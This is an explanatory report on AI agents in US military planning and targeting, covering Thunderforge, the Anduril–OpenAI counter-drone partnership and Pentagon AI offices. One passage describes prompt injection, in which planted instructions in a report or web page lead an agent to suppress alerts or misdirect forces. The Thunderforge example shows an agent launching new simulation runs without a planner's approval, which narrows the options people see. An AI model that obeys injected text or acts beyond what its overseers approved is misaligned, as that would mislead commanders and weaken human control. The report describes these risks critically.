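# Agentic AI programs in US defense planning and command, 2024–2026

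## Agents, military planning and the Pentagon's AI offices

Since late 2024 the United States military has been testing AI agents, and in some places using them, in the headquarters where officers plan operations and direct forces. An agent is software that lets a language model pursue a goal over several steps and use tools such as databases and simulators. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text, code or commands in reply to a prompt. Most of the agents' work is staff work, such as gathering data on units and supplies, drafting and simulating options for a commander, proposing targets, and writing orders. The best-known programs are Thunderforge, a prototype for war planning, and the Maven Smart System, a battle-management platform that shows forces, sensors and targets on one display and lets staff assign tasks from it. Commercial companies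 build most of this software, and Pentagon offices that have changed their names more than once pay for it.

### From chat assistant to agent

GAO, Congress's audit office, noted in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that there is no agreed definition of an agent. It uses a shop's customer service to distinguish agents from generative systems. A generative system can answer a question about an order, while an agent can work with other software to process the return. Other definitions are based on independence. Friar and Payne (2025) write in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a study for a Pentagon information center, that agents act "with minimal human intervention". But "minimal" is a matter of degree, so a buyer can learn fairly little from the label "agent" about how much a product does alone. It is more useful to follow one request through both a generative system and an agent.

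Suppose a planner at a naval headquarters wants to know whether a certain ship can reach a launch position, the patch of sea from which it would fire its missiles, with enough fuel left. (All the figures here are invented.)

The planner first tries a chat assistant with no connection to the headquarters' data. The assistant can explain how to divide distance by speed to get hours, multiply by the fuel burned per hour, and subtract the result from the fuel aboard. Without the ship's actual fuel level, it may request the number or substitute a typical figure for that class of ship, which will look just as plausible as a real one. If the planner pastes in the right numbers, the assistant will probably do the calculation correctly. The planner still has to find those numbers, notice if one is out of date, think of the next question and copy the answer into a document. After each reply, the assistant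 does nothing until the next prompt.

With an agent, the same typed question sets off a sequence:

1. Plan. The language model breaks the request into parts: the fuel aboard, the route, the rate of consumption, the time by which the ship must arrive, and the reserve it has to keep.
2. Query. The software sends requests to the databases that hold these facts. They return 900 tons of fuel, a route of 1,400 nautical miles, a deadline of 80 hours and a required reserve of 400 tons.
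3. Calculate. The model passes the numbers to a calculator or a simulator instead of composing an answer as text. At 20 knots the trip takes 70 hours and burns 8 tons an hour, or 560 tons in all. That leaves 340 tons, which is 60 too few.
4. Check. The software compares the result with the reserve and the deadline, finds that it fails, and calculates again. At 16 knots the ship would keep plenty of fuel but need more than 87 hours. At 18 knots it burns 6.2 tons an hour, arrives in about 78 hours and keeps 418 tons. That passes.
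5. Draft. The model writes a short note: the ship can make it at 18 knots, with 18 tons to spare above the reserve. The note lists where each figure came from and how old it is.
6. Stop. The software waits for the planner, whose approval it needs before it can send anything to the ship or change any schedule.

Nobody told the software to try 18 knots. It got there because the first result failed a test, and this return from checking to calculating is most of what people mean when they call a system agentic. Scale AI, the San Francisco company that leads the Thunderforge contract, describes the same cycle in Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) as "interpret, act, observe, update". (The paper is a vendor's account of its own product line. It is useful on how the parts fit together and much less so on how well they work.)

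The sequence needs checks that catch errors. In beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, an extract from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Bryce Goodman, who leads Thunderforge for the government, warns that a language model might present a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. Software can catch that error by comparing the route with a chart, but a three-day-old fuel report is harder to catch because the number looks normal. In many headquarters, the query would fail before there was a plan to check. In 2026, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, studied how the military resupplies Army units with ammunition and plans daily air sorties. It found that access to data was the main obstacle to useful AI in both processes. Much of the data sits with individual units, in PowerPoint slides or in spreadsheets that only one unit uses.

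Larger systems split a job among several agents. One might handle fuel, another might assess threats along the route, and a third might check their work for faults. Orchestration software divides the work, passes results between the agents and controls what each may use. Scale AI describes a central coordinator that routes tasks and enforces "least-privilege access", meaning that each agent gets only the permissions its task needs. The fuel agent, for example, needs to read the fuel table but not to change it or message the ship.

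These permissions limit the damage when something goes wrong, however good or bad the model is. A chat assistant misled by an enemy gives its reader bad analysis. A misled agent that can task sensors or draft orders could suppress an alert or send scarce forces to the wrong place, and Scale AI lists both among the dangers. It also describes an attack in which an adversary plants instructions in a report or web page that the agent will read, and the language model follows them because it does not reliably separate instructions from data.

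Military writing about supervision distinguishes a human in the loop, who must approve each action, from a human on the loop, who supervises and can intervene. Which term applies depends on the action. The planner in the example approves nothing between typing the question and receiving the finished note, so is at best on the loop for that stretch, but is in the loop for any message to the ship. Dan Tadross, who heads Scale AI's public-sector business, blurs this when he describes being in the loop as "micromanaging a single process", as beSpacific's extract quotes him, and being on the loop as applying judgment to the options the agents generate. A commander who must choose an option before anything happens is in the loop for that choice, in the ordinary sense of the term. So a company can advertise a move to "on the loop" even though the commander still approves the same decisions as before.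 It seems a more serious problem that a headquarters can truthfully promise a human in the loop even when nobody has reviewed dozens of the steps that shaped the page the human signs.

The Pentagon usually calls such systems decision support, meaning software that prepares information or options for a person who makes the decision. The term covers software that drafts a note about fuel as well as software that produces a list of proposed targets.

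### Where agents fit into planning and targeting

Much of the planning in the cases below happens at combatant commands, the US military headquarters responsible for operations in a region or for a function such as transport. Their staffs share a seven-step method, the Joint Planning Process. *Joint Planning Process (JPP)*, from the military reference publisher The Lightning Press, sets out the steps.

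The first step is planning initiation, in which leaders direct a staff to prepare for a contingency. In mission analysis, the staff works out what it has to achieve, with which forces and under what limits. It then develops courses of action (COAs), each a complete option for carrying out the mission that specifies which forces go where, in what order and with what supplies. In the fourth step, analysis and wargaming, the staff plays each COA against the enemy's likely responses. The staff then compares the COAs, the commander approves one, and the staff writes the plan or order that tells units what to do. In a crisis, a staff may run several steps at once.

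The question about the ship's fuel would come up during course of action (COA) development, when planners check whether an option is possible. It might come up again during wargaming if an enemy move forces the ship onto a longer route.

Military planning is slow. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) lists some of what a planner has to collect: the latest locations of potential targets, readiness reports, transport timetables, the loads that bridges and ports can bear, and stocks of ammunition and spare parts. Because the data is held in incompatible old computer systems, staff officers spend hundreds of hours assembling it before they can analyze anything. Scale AI, which sells a remedy for this delay, says the whole process can take up to two years for the largest plans, those covering a theater of war. It adds that simulations need specialists and can take days to run, so staffs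 often drop rigorous modeling first in a crisis.

Agents could be used at nearly any step of planning. *AI's New Frontier in War Planning*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2024, was an early public case for trying them. Richard Farnell and Kira Coffey, two officers on fellowships at Harvard, wanted agents to help produce courses of action, rank targets as conditions changed, predict shortages of fuel and munitions, and write and distribute the orders that follow a decision. They conceded that much remained to learn about the risks, and about how such systems would hold up when an enemy attacks communications, but they thought waiting was riskier.

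The stage of planning at which an agent is used affects how easily a person can catch its mistakes. If it misreads a readiness report during mission analysis, the error carries into every course of action (COA) that depends on that unit, and a commander comparing three finished options has little chance of seeing it. An error in a drafted order is easier to find, because someone can check the order against the approved COA if they have time.

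Targeting has its own process, which takes the commander's objectives and works toward particular strikes. The targeting cycle is the sequence from finding and identifying a target, through choosing and approving a strike, to assessing its effect. A student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff divides it into six phases:

1. setting the end state and the commander's objectives;
2. developing and prioritizing targets;
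3. analyzing which capabilities could affect them;
4. the commander's decision and the assignment of forces;
5. mission planning and execution;
6. assessment.

Some targets appear too late for this deliberate routine. For those, Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) doctrine has a faster sequence called dynamic targeting: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means to establish where the target is, and "target" here means to choose a weapon and obtain approval. A U.S. Army manual lists the same six steps. Officers and journalists often call the whole sequence the kill chain.

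War planning and targeting run at different speeds. A war plan may go unused for years, while the targeting cycle repeats throughout a campaign. CSET reports that the related cycle for planning each day's air sorties takes 72 hours, and suggests that software could shorten it. When an agent helps write a contingency plan, many people therefore have months to review it and object before any use of force. During a campaign, one person may have only a few minutes to review a target that an agent proposes.

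### The offices and their names

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) is the Pentagon's outreach arm to Silicon Valley. It looks for commercial technology and pays companies to build military prototypes from it. To last, a prototype generally has to become a program of record, an acquisition program that the department has formally approved and includes in its budget.

DIU finds the companies, and its partner in most of this work, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), spreads their AI through the department. CDAO's *Organization* traces the office to four bodies: the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service, the Chief Data Officer and a data-analytics program called Advana. The department consolidated them in 2022. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering on August 14, 2025, according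 to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* describes a later reorganization that put DIU under the same official, Emil Michael, who is also the department's chief technology officer.

On November 13, 2026, the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, or SIO. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) carries the announcement, in which the department promised that existing programs, solicitations and partnerships would continue without interruption. The new name follows an executive order of September 2026, in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". Nothing technical changed with it. Researchers usually keep "superintelligence"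 for hypothetical systems that exceed human general intelligence, as Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, pointed out, and the order did not alter existing regulations on AI. (The office has also taken most of its officials' names off its website.)

The parent department also has two names. Officials have called the Department of Defense the Department of War since September 2025, under an executive order that made this a secondary designation. Simkins (2026) reported in June 2026 that committees in both houses of Congress had voted that year to put the change into law, but Vincent wrote in late November that a formal change still needed an act of Congress. Official documents from 2026 mostly use "War" and "DoW", while much of the press still uses "Defense" and "DOD".

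US Indo-Pacific Command (INDOPACOM) has tried out more of these systems in public view than most commands. In June 2026 the Pentagon restored the name it had used until 2018, Pacific Command (PACOM), so articles from before and after the change use different names for the same headquarters. Its area still runs from the waters off the US West Coast to India's western border, according to Breaking Defense's *Goodbye INDOPACOM* (2026).

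### From the Rapid Capabilities Cell to the Pace-Setting Projects

In December 2024 the CDAO and DIU set up the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to run generative AI pilots across the department. The cell started with 15 use cases, some in warfighting and the rest in enterprise management, the Pentagon's term for its office and business functions. According to CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, the areas came from Task Force Lima, which had been studying generative AI for the department and closed the same month. The office's description of the cell is about large language models and "frontier models", the most capable ones from commercial laboratories.

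In May 2025 Bob Stephenson, then Indo-Pacific Command's director of requirements and resources, told a reporter that a large language model was "just a stepping stone to agentic warfare". Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reports that the command was already using such a model to assess courses of action, and that Stephenson hoped AI would eventually help it follow a fight in progress. In July the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

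On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the whole force that made agents an official priority. In that memo, the Department of War (2026) named seven Pace-Setting Projects, each with a single accountable leader.

| Project | Mission area | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Find, test and scale new ways of fighting with and against AI, by pairing elite units with technology companies |
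| Agent Network | Warfighting | Develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Speed up AI-enabled simulation and connect it more closely with development and operations |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" whose results people can interpret |
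| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Give three million military and civilian staff direct access to leading AI models |
| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | Write the playbook for building and deploying agents in office work |

Two of the seven have "agent" in their names. Agent Network, which the CDAO launched with Indo-Pacific Command, is the closest to command decisions. GenAI.mil began as a chat service for the whole department, and Ender's Foundry concerns the kind of simulator that a planning agent would use.

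Hegseth required monthly demonstrations of progress to senior officials and a first demonstration by the intended users within six months, by early July 2026. He ordered that projects be measured by speed of deployment, operational cycle time, usage and "mission impact", a term he did not define. A project could satisfy the first three measures while producing mediocre plans. In the same memo, he called for "any lawful use" language in the department's AI contracts.

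Rules specific to agents came more slowly. In February 2026, weeks after the strategy, the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) cited a Pentagon information center's statement that it knew of no official guidance or policy specifically on agentic AI. General rules on AI, weapons and targeting still applied.

Because the names shift and "agent" covers so much, five questions help in comparing one program with another:

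1. What starts the system? In the fuel example it was a planner's question. Other systems start when a sensor reports something, or run continuously, and then no person has framed the problem first.
2. Which steps does it perform? "Generates courses of action" can describe a paragraph of text, or an option that the software has costed in fuel and tested in a simulator.
3. What can it read, and what can it change? An agent that reads a fuel table and writes a note differs greatly from one that can redirect a drone.
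4. What does a person decide? The answer should include when the person decides, how long they have and what they can see besides the system's own summary.
5. What evidence exists? A company's announcement is evidence of a contract or an intention. A demonstration shows that the software ran under conditions its organizers chose. A report of use shows that staff turned to the system in their work, and usually leaves open how often it was wrong.

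## The Anduril–OpenAI counter-drone partnership

On December 4, 2024, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anduril, a defense company that builds drones, sensors and interceptors, announced that they would work together on defenses against drones. They planned to combine OpenAI's models with Lattice, the Anduril software that connects sensors and weapons and shows an operator what the sensors have found. (Lattice is also a component of Thunderforge.)

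In the joint press release, which appears in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership*, the companies promised to "explore" how advanced models could pull together urgent data, reduce the burden on operators and improve their picture of the situation. The models would be trained on Anduril's library of data about drone threats and counter-drone operations. The companies mentioned GPT-4o and o1 as examples of OpenAI's products but did not specify which model they would use, where it would run or what it could command.

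The companies said they aimed to improve the ability of counter-drone systems to "detect, assess and respond to" aerial threats, which covers the whole defense, including radars and interceptors. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* tied the phrase more closely to the models, reporting that the project would pursue all three "by training OpenAI models on Anduril's data". An Anduril spokesperson described a narrower role for the models in Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?*, saying they would help "assess drone threats more quickly and accurately" so that operators could make better decisions, without mentioning detection or response.

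The companies disclosed no financial terms. Defense One suggested the deal might be connected to a new $100 million Pentagon contract for integrating battlefield data. That contract was apparently the award Military Times (2024) reported the same week, in which the CDAO paid Anduril to expand Lattice Mesh, a data-distribution network the department already used on a small scale.

### A counter-drone engagement

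Suppose a small drone is flying toward an air base at 40 meters per second, about 90 miles an hour, and radar detects it 4 kilometers away. (These figures are invented.) It will arrive in 100 seconds. The defenders want to hit it at least 1 kilometer from the base, which gives them 75 seconds. An interceptor flying at 100 meters per second needs 10 seconds to cover that kilometer, so they have 65 seconds for everything before the launch.

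| Step | What happens | Before the partnership | What the announcement added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar registers a moving object | Lattice, automatically | A general aim of better detection, with no stated task for the models |
| Track | Software links successive radar returns into one path and predicts the next position | Lattice, automatically | No stated task |
| Classify | A camera turns to that position, and image recognition labels the object a quadcopter rather than a bird | Lattice, automatically | Quicker, more accurate assessment |
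| Judge intent | Someone works out whether it belongs to an attacker, a smuggler, a hobbyist or a friendly unit | The operator, using Lattice's alert and track | The likeliest role: pulling together urgent data for the operator |
| Choose an interceptor | The defense selects a jammer, a gun or an interceptor drone | Lattice presents options and the operator chooses | Perhaps better information for the choice |
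| Authorize | A person with the authority permits the engagement | The operator | Nothing |
| Fire | Software calculates the intercept, and the weapon launches | The weapon system, on the operator's command | Nothing |
| Assess | Sensors check whether the drone fell or needs a second shot | Sensors and the operator | No stated task |

The third column is based on several descriptions of Lattice. Janes describes a British base-protection contract in which Lattice, connected to sentry towers, ground sensors and small drones, detected, classified and tracked targets autonomously, then alerted operators and presented options. Warrior Maven reports much the same division of work in a contract with US special operations forces, where a tower carries the radar, the cameras and the computers that process their data, so the first steps can run on site. According to Anduril's company profile at IDGA,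 a defense conference organizer, Lattice "automates the detect-track-identify phases of the kill chain", and human operators counter the threat.

These steps do not need a language model, since radar processing, tracking filters and image-recognition networks all existed long before ChatGPT. The obvious gap was in judging intent, because the useful evidence is often in documents that a tracking algorithm cannot read, such as a flight schedule, an airspace closure notice or last night's report of a drone over the fence. The companies did not publish a design, but a plausible one would convert the track and the camera's label into text, add those documents and ask the model for a two-line assessment. Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, told the venture capital firm a16z that AI would add the most value in war by dealing with scale, as the number of sensors and the information from them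 kept growing.

### Time and errors

A tracking algorithm does a small amount of arithmetic with each radar update. A language model generates its answer piece by piece, so longer answers take more time, and models such as o1 also work through a long chain of reasoning before they reply. If the assessment takes 5 seconds, the drone in the example flies another 200 meters. The defenders have time for one such delay. If ten drones arrive together, the software can assess them in parallel, but one operator still has about a minute to read ten assessments and act on them. The model saves time only if the operator reads its summary instead of looking at the tracks and camera images, which offer the best chance of noticing that the summary is wrong.

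The two kinds of software also fail differently. A tracker might place a drone 15 meters from its true position, but it normally includes an estimate of the uncertainty, and the next radar return moves the estimated position closer to the true one. Trackers also make worse mistakes, such as swapping the identities of two drones that cross paths, but engineers can count those by replaying recorded flights and comparing the tracker's output with the drones' known positions.

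A language model might generate a description of a track as a friendly supply drone on its normal route because the track matches yesterday's schedule. If the description is wrong, the next radar return will not correct it, since a hostile drone on that route produces the same track. The incorrect description will probably read as smoothly as a correct one, and it concerns the step where the operator most needs help. Mistaking a hostile drone for a friendly one can let an attack through, while the opposite mistake can lead the operator to shoot down a friendly aircraft.

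Anduril's library of recorded drone encounters might be of limited help in judging intent. A model can learn from the recordings what a type of drone looks like and how it flies. It can learn intent only from encounters where someone later found out who was flying the drone and why, and nobody has done so for many of the unexplained drones near bases.

The project was an aid to the operator, and nothing in its public description makes it agentic. The companies described models that summarize information for the people making decisions; Schimpf spoke of helping operators make "faster, more accurate decisions". A radar contact in Lattice starts the sequence without a typed request, but a sensor trigger alone does not make a language model an agent. A model that could choose tools, redirect a camera when a label looked doubtful and then reassess the object would be an agent even if it could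 never control a weapon, but the companies did not describe one. As announced, the more autonomous part of the combination was Lattice itself, which ran the first three steps without language models.

### OpenAI's policy and the objections

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare." The company then rewrote the policy and removed the second phrase, The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). Niko Felix, a spokesperson, said that nobody, including the military, could use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure others or destroy property, but that OpenAI wanted to allow some national security work.

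In October, OpenAI (2024) restated its bans on using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. It added that its product policy and national security teams formally review every proposed national security use. Its examples of acceptable work included cyber defense, logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm, but not air defense. The Anduril announcement came six weeks later.

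The deal is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the policy, because an interceptor is a weapon and shooting down a drone destroys somebody's property. OpenAI's leaders defended the deal by its purpose, telling staff that it covered only defensive systems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*, which summarizes a Washington Post story based on internal messages. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also stressed the protection of US personnel. The company could also have argued that its model would only inform the operator who uses the weapon, but that argument would permit almost any targeting aid, including one for attacks. The review was internal, so outsiders cannot tell how OpenAI weighed these points.

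Employees began objecting on internal forums the day of the announcement, though some supported the deal. The objectors asked how OpenAI would keep its technology from being used against crewed aircraft or for other military purposes. The question was fair, since the companies' announcement listed "legacy manned platforms" among the aerial threats facing US forces. It also had a technical basis, because software that combines tracks and reports to decide whether an aircraft is hostile works in much the same way whether or not there is a pilot inside, and whether the user is guarding a base or looking for something to attack. Any limit would have to come from the contract, the data the model received through Lattice, and oversight.

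One OpenAI employee accused the company of playing down the implications of working with a weapons maker. Anduril also develops autonomous drones that can carry out lethal attacks. Executives replied that democratically elected governments need advanced technology, and that authoritarian states would pursue military AI regardless. Some employees answered that the United States arms authoritarian allies too. That objection weakens the claim that American military technology serves only democracies, but not the simpler argument that soldiers need a defense against drone attacks.

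Two sharp outside criticisms came eleven months before the deal, in response to the January rewrite. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that it would be "disingenuous" to contribute to warfighting platforms while denying any part in weapons, because a weapon belongs to a larger system that includes command and control. Her argument applies to Lattice, which is a command-and-control system. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specializes in the safety of autonomous systems, argued that the new policy put legality ahead of safety, and that models prone to bias and invented facts could only make military operations less precise and more harmful to civilians. Her point about invented facts applies directly to judging a drone's intent. Her prediction is too sweeping, though, because a model that finds the right flight schedule could also prevent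 a wrongful shot. Testing could show which effect is larger, but the companies published no tests.

OpenAI later abandoned the distinction its executives had used to reassure staff. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) introduced new principles on July 8, 2026. In the accompanying document, OpenAI wrote that it does not think "the right line is a categorical distinction between offense and defense", because the same capability can count as either depending on its purpose and context. The employees had made a similar point in 2024. The company now promises "heightened scrutiny" for systems that perform critical targeting functions, but it does not require a human decision for every action. People may instead set the type of target, the area and the duration in advance, an arrangement that would fit an automated defense against drones well.

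### What followed through 2026

As of early December 2026, no public announcement or press report appears to name a fielded product, contract or test in which OpenAI's models work inside Lattice against drones. In June 2025, Lovelace (2025) wrote in the Washington Times that OpenAI was "busy at work" with Anduril, but relied on the original announcement for details.

Lattice itself did well over the same period. On October 15, 2025, *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* (Ames, 2025) announced that Anduril had won a competition for counter-drone fire control, the software that works out how to hit a target and directs the weapon. On November 10, Anduril said the Army had chosen Lattice for its Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver program. The company said the system combines sensor data, automates fire control and lets one operator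 manage several threats at once (ASDNews, *Anduril Selected for US Army's Integrated Battle Command Sys*, 2025).

Anduril supported that announcement with a seven-day trial at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. DefenseScoop's *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program* (2025) reports the company's claims that Lattice connected to an unfamiliar sensor and an unfamiliar weapon within hours, and that its live-fire intercepts achieved four kills out of four. The quick connection is useful evidence because incompatible equipment is a standing problem in air defense. The four intercepts are weak evidence of reliability, since a system that hits half the time would score four out of four in one trial out of sixteen. Neither Ames nor DefenseScoop mentions OpenAI, so the result is not evidence about OpenAI's models.

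Lattice then spread beyond the Army. Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the military's counter-drone task force, chose it as a common command system under an $87 million order, according to Unmanned Airspace's *JIATF-401 USD87M contract is Anduril’s first task order under new enterprise agreement*. Army Col. Tony Lindh, who helps run acquisitions for the task force, called Lattice "proven" in a statement that Joint Base San Antonio published.

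In September 2026, US Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, used Lattice as the central system for an exercise called Falcon Peak, again at Yuma. Vincent (2026) reported in *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* that at least 20 vendors had to feed their sensor, tracking and targeting data into it. A command spokesperson told reporters that one purpose was to distinguish adversaries' drones from hobbyists', the step where a language model seemed most likely to help. Vincent does not mention OpenAI either.

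The silence may mean that the work is secret, that it ended quietly, or that Anduril uses the models in development, where customers never see them. The companies had promised only to explore using OpenAI's models. But Anduril freely publicizes its counter-drone successes, so after two years without a mention, the models probably did not become an important selling point of Lattice.

OpenAI's known drone work is outside its partnership with Anduril. In February 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had joined two defense companies in a Pentagon contest to control drone swarms by voice. Its models would turn a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions, but would not be used for flying the swarm, integrating weapons or targeting. According to The Decoder's account of Bloomberg's reporting, several defense officials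 also wanted generative AI limited to translating commands.

Another obstacle is where the model runs. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman would limit deployment under a later Pentagon agreement to the cloud, excluding "edge systems", a category that can include aircraft and drones. That agreement does not necessarily govern OpenAI's deal with Anduril, but a counter-drone post that depends on a distant data center loses its language model if the enemy jams the link. Customers can download OpenAI's open-weight models and run them offline, and CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) points to reporting that the military and its contractors were interested in them. No public report appears to connect those models with Lattice.

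## Thunderforge and war planning at two combatant commands

In 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) asked companies for software that could speed up joint planning "while maintaining rigor and human judgment". The project that followed, Thunderforge, is a prototype for Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, the headquarters that would plan a war with China or with Russia. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* lists what the military wanted the software to do:

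- take in and summarize large volumes of planning material;
- identify the important facts, patterns and relationships in it;
- draft operations plans, concept plans and operations orders;
- wargame courses of action automatically, and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks.

The jobs near the end of the list are more valuable to a commander, but some are harder to check. An officer can compare a summary with its sources, or a draft order with the course of action (COA) the commander approved. But if one COA beats another in an automated wargame, the officer has little to compare the result with except a second wargame.

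DIU announced on March 5, 2025, that Scale AI had won the prototype contract, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. The announcement did not give the contract's value, according to Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia*. The two commands were to use the system to develop campaigns, allocate resources across a theater and make strategic assessments. DIU hoped to extend it to the other combatant commands if it worked. Adm. Samuel Paparo, the commander of Indo-Pacific Command, had said in February that his headquarters was already using a large language model to help commanders make decisions.

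According to Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025), Microsoft would provide language models, Anduril would build Scale AI's language-model software into the modeling and simulation side of Lattice, and Scale AI would lead the work on the agents. Scale AI promised that the agents would be "always under human oversight" but did not explain what the oversight would consist of.

### The design

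The IEEE Spectrum article excerpted by beSpacific says the agents mainly critique war plans. Several agents review a plan in parallel, each from the perspective of a different military domain, and flag weaknesses that the human planners missed. At that point in 2025, linking the agents to internal databases and military simulators was still a goal.

The fullest public description of the system is the "Agentic Planning" case study in a January 2026 paper from Scale AI, the contractor. Because it is the contractor's own account, it is a better guide to the system's design than to its performance. The case study describes three layers. The top layer is an interface where planners type requests in ordinary language. In the middle layer, agents call other software and turn the results into answers. The bottom layer holds simulation models that the military has already validated.

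One of the first simulators to join that bottom layer is SAFE-SiM, which came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It runs faster than real time and simulates operations from the seafloor to space, including cyber and electronic warfare. A staff can use it to see how a campaign might unfold with different forces or supplies.

The military has hundreds of such models. Operations research/systems analysts (ORSAs) load the data, run the model and interpret the results. With Thunderforge, a planner would type a question, and an agent would set up the run and extract the findings. Other agents could then change the variables and start further runs without waiting for a request. Scale AI says staffs could test a course of action in hours or days instead of weeks or months, leaving ORSAs free for harder problems.

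Scale AI also says that Thunderforge focuses on planning steps that need more judgment, such as developing courses of action, and is not meant to speed up paperwork, which language models already do easily. The emphasis has shifted since 2024, when the military's list of wants included draft plans and orders.

It is hard to tell from Scale AI's publications how much of this already runs. The January paper describes agents running "thousands or even hundreds of thousands of permutations" as something the system does. But in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a blog post introducing the paper, Tadross and Jonker (2026), who both work for Scale AI, wrote that agents "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight.

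### One course of action, from request to commander

Scale AI has described how planners start simulations, question the results and select options, but not the controls for editing or rejecting the agents' work. The points where planners intervene in this example are therefore a reconstruction, and the figures are made up.

A staff has 12 days to get 6,000 tons of ammunition to an island that an enemy may try to cut off. One option is to send four cargo ships through a northern strait to the island's main port.

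The planner types in the objective, the deadline, the available ships and any limits, such as staying out of a neighboring country's waters. Choosing what to enter is probably the planner's most important decision, because the agents will work toward the objective as written.

Agents query the databases and find a six-day voyage and a port that can unload 2,000 tons a day, so the voyage and unloading would take nine days. The planner knows that a crane broke last week and lowers the rate to 1,500 tons a day, which raises the total to ten days. If the planner hadn't noticed that the rate was out of date, the error would probably have gone uncorrected, since all the later steps use the same figure.

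The specialized agents then review the option for weaknesses. One flags submarines in the strait, another flags two days without fighter cover, and a third flags the reliance on a single port. The planner rejects the warning about fighter cover because an ally promised aircraft that morning, and accepts the other two.

Next, an agent sets up the option in a simulator and runs it 500 times with varying weather, breakdowns and enemy positions. The cargo arrives on time in 410 runs, or 82 percent. Many of the failures involve damage to the port, so another agent, without a planner's request or approval, starts 500 new runs in which half the cargo goes to a small southern harbor. On-time arrivals rise to 465 runs, or 93 percent.

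The software combines the criticisms and results into a comparison for the planner. The southern harbor has the better score, but the planner rejects it because the island's government has refused access, which nobody had entered in the simulator. The planner sends the commander the 82 percent version and two other options, and the commander approves one.

The planner could intervene at four points here, but an agent decided to vary the port rather than, for example, the departure date. A planner who sees only the finished comparison may never learn that leaving two days earlier would have worked better. Scale AI describes planners selecting from "a structured set" of scenarios, so the agents' choice of what to explore limits what the planner can choose.

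### What the physics can catch

Bryce Goodman, the program lead, has warned of plans that send warships through Australia. According to IEEE Spectrum's account of his remarks, the deeper problem is that such a plan seems thoughtful until someone questions its reasoning and finds no real logical coherence.

A physics-based simulator would stop the warship at the Australian coast. It can also catch a ship that runs out of fuel, an aircraft sent beyond its range, a missile fired at something its radar cannot see, or a convoy that arrives after the battle. Plans often fail in these ways, and a language model working only with text can easily miss such errors, so it makes sense to pair the two kinds of software. Others have done this. Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory that does military research, has worked on connecting language models to AFSIM, a simulation framework widely used by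 the military. Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025) reports that the laboratory designed its tools to guard against language models' tendency to produce false information.

But a plan can be physically possible and still make no sense. The convoy might deliver its ammunition on time for a type of gun that the commander has decided not to send. The simulator still gives that plan a high score because every movement in it is possible.

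An agent can also introduce errors when it translates the plan into the simulator's settings. For example, the written COA might have the ships sailing with their radars off, but the agent leaves that setting at its default. The simulator then accurately models a different plan. An ORSA who set up the run by hand might well notice the mismatch. Scale AI presents running simulations without specialists as a benefit, and it does save time, but it removes a person who was well placed to catch this kind of mistake.

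Running a simulation more times does not correct a wrong assumption. Going from 500 runs to 50,000 reduces the random error in the 82 percent figure from about three points in either direction to about a third of a point. But if the simulated enemy has three submarines and the real one has six, all 50,000 runs share that error, and the smaller margin makes the result look more trustworthy.

The enemy's decisions are even harder to simulate. A simulator can calculate whether a submarine could reach the convoy, but not whether its captain would try. A language model playing the enemy may repeat history instead of responding to the situation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, report that France invaded Russia in 1812 in every one of their Napoleonic wargames with AI players, whatever else had happened in the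 game. They add that repeating a game with the same model cannot expose a bias the model brings to every run.

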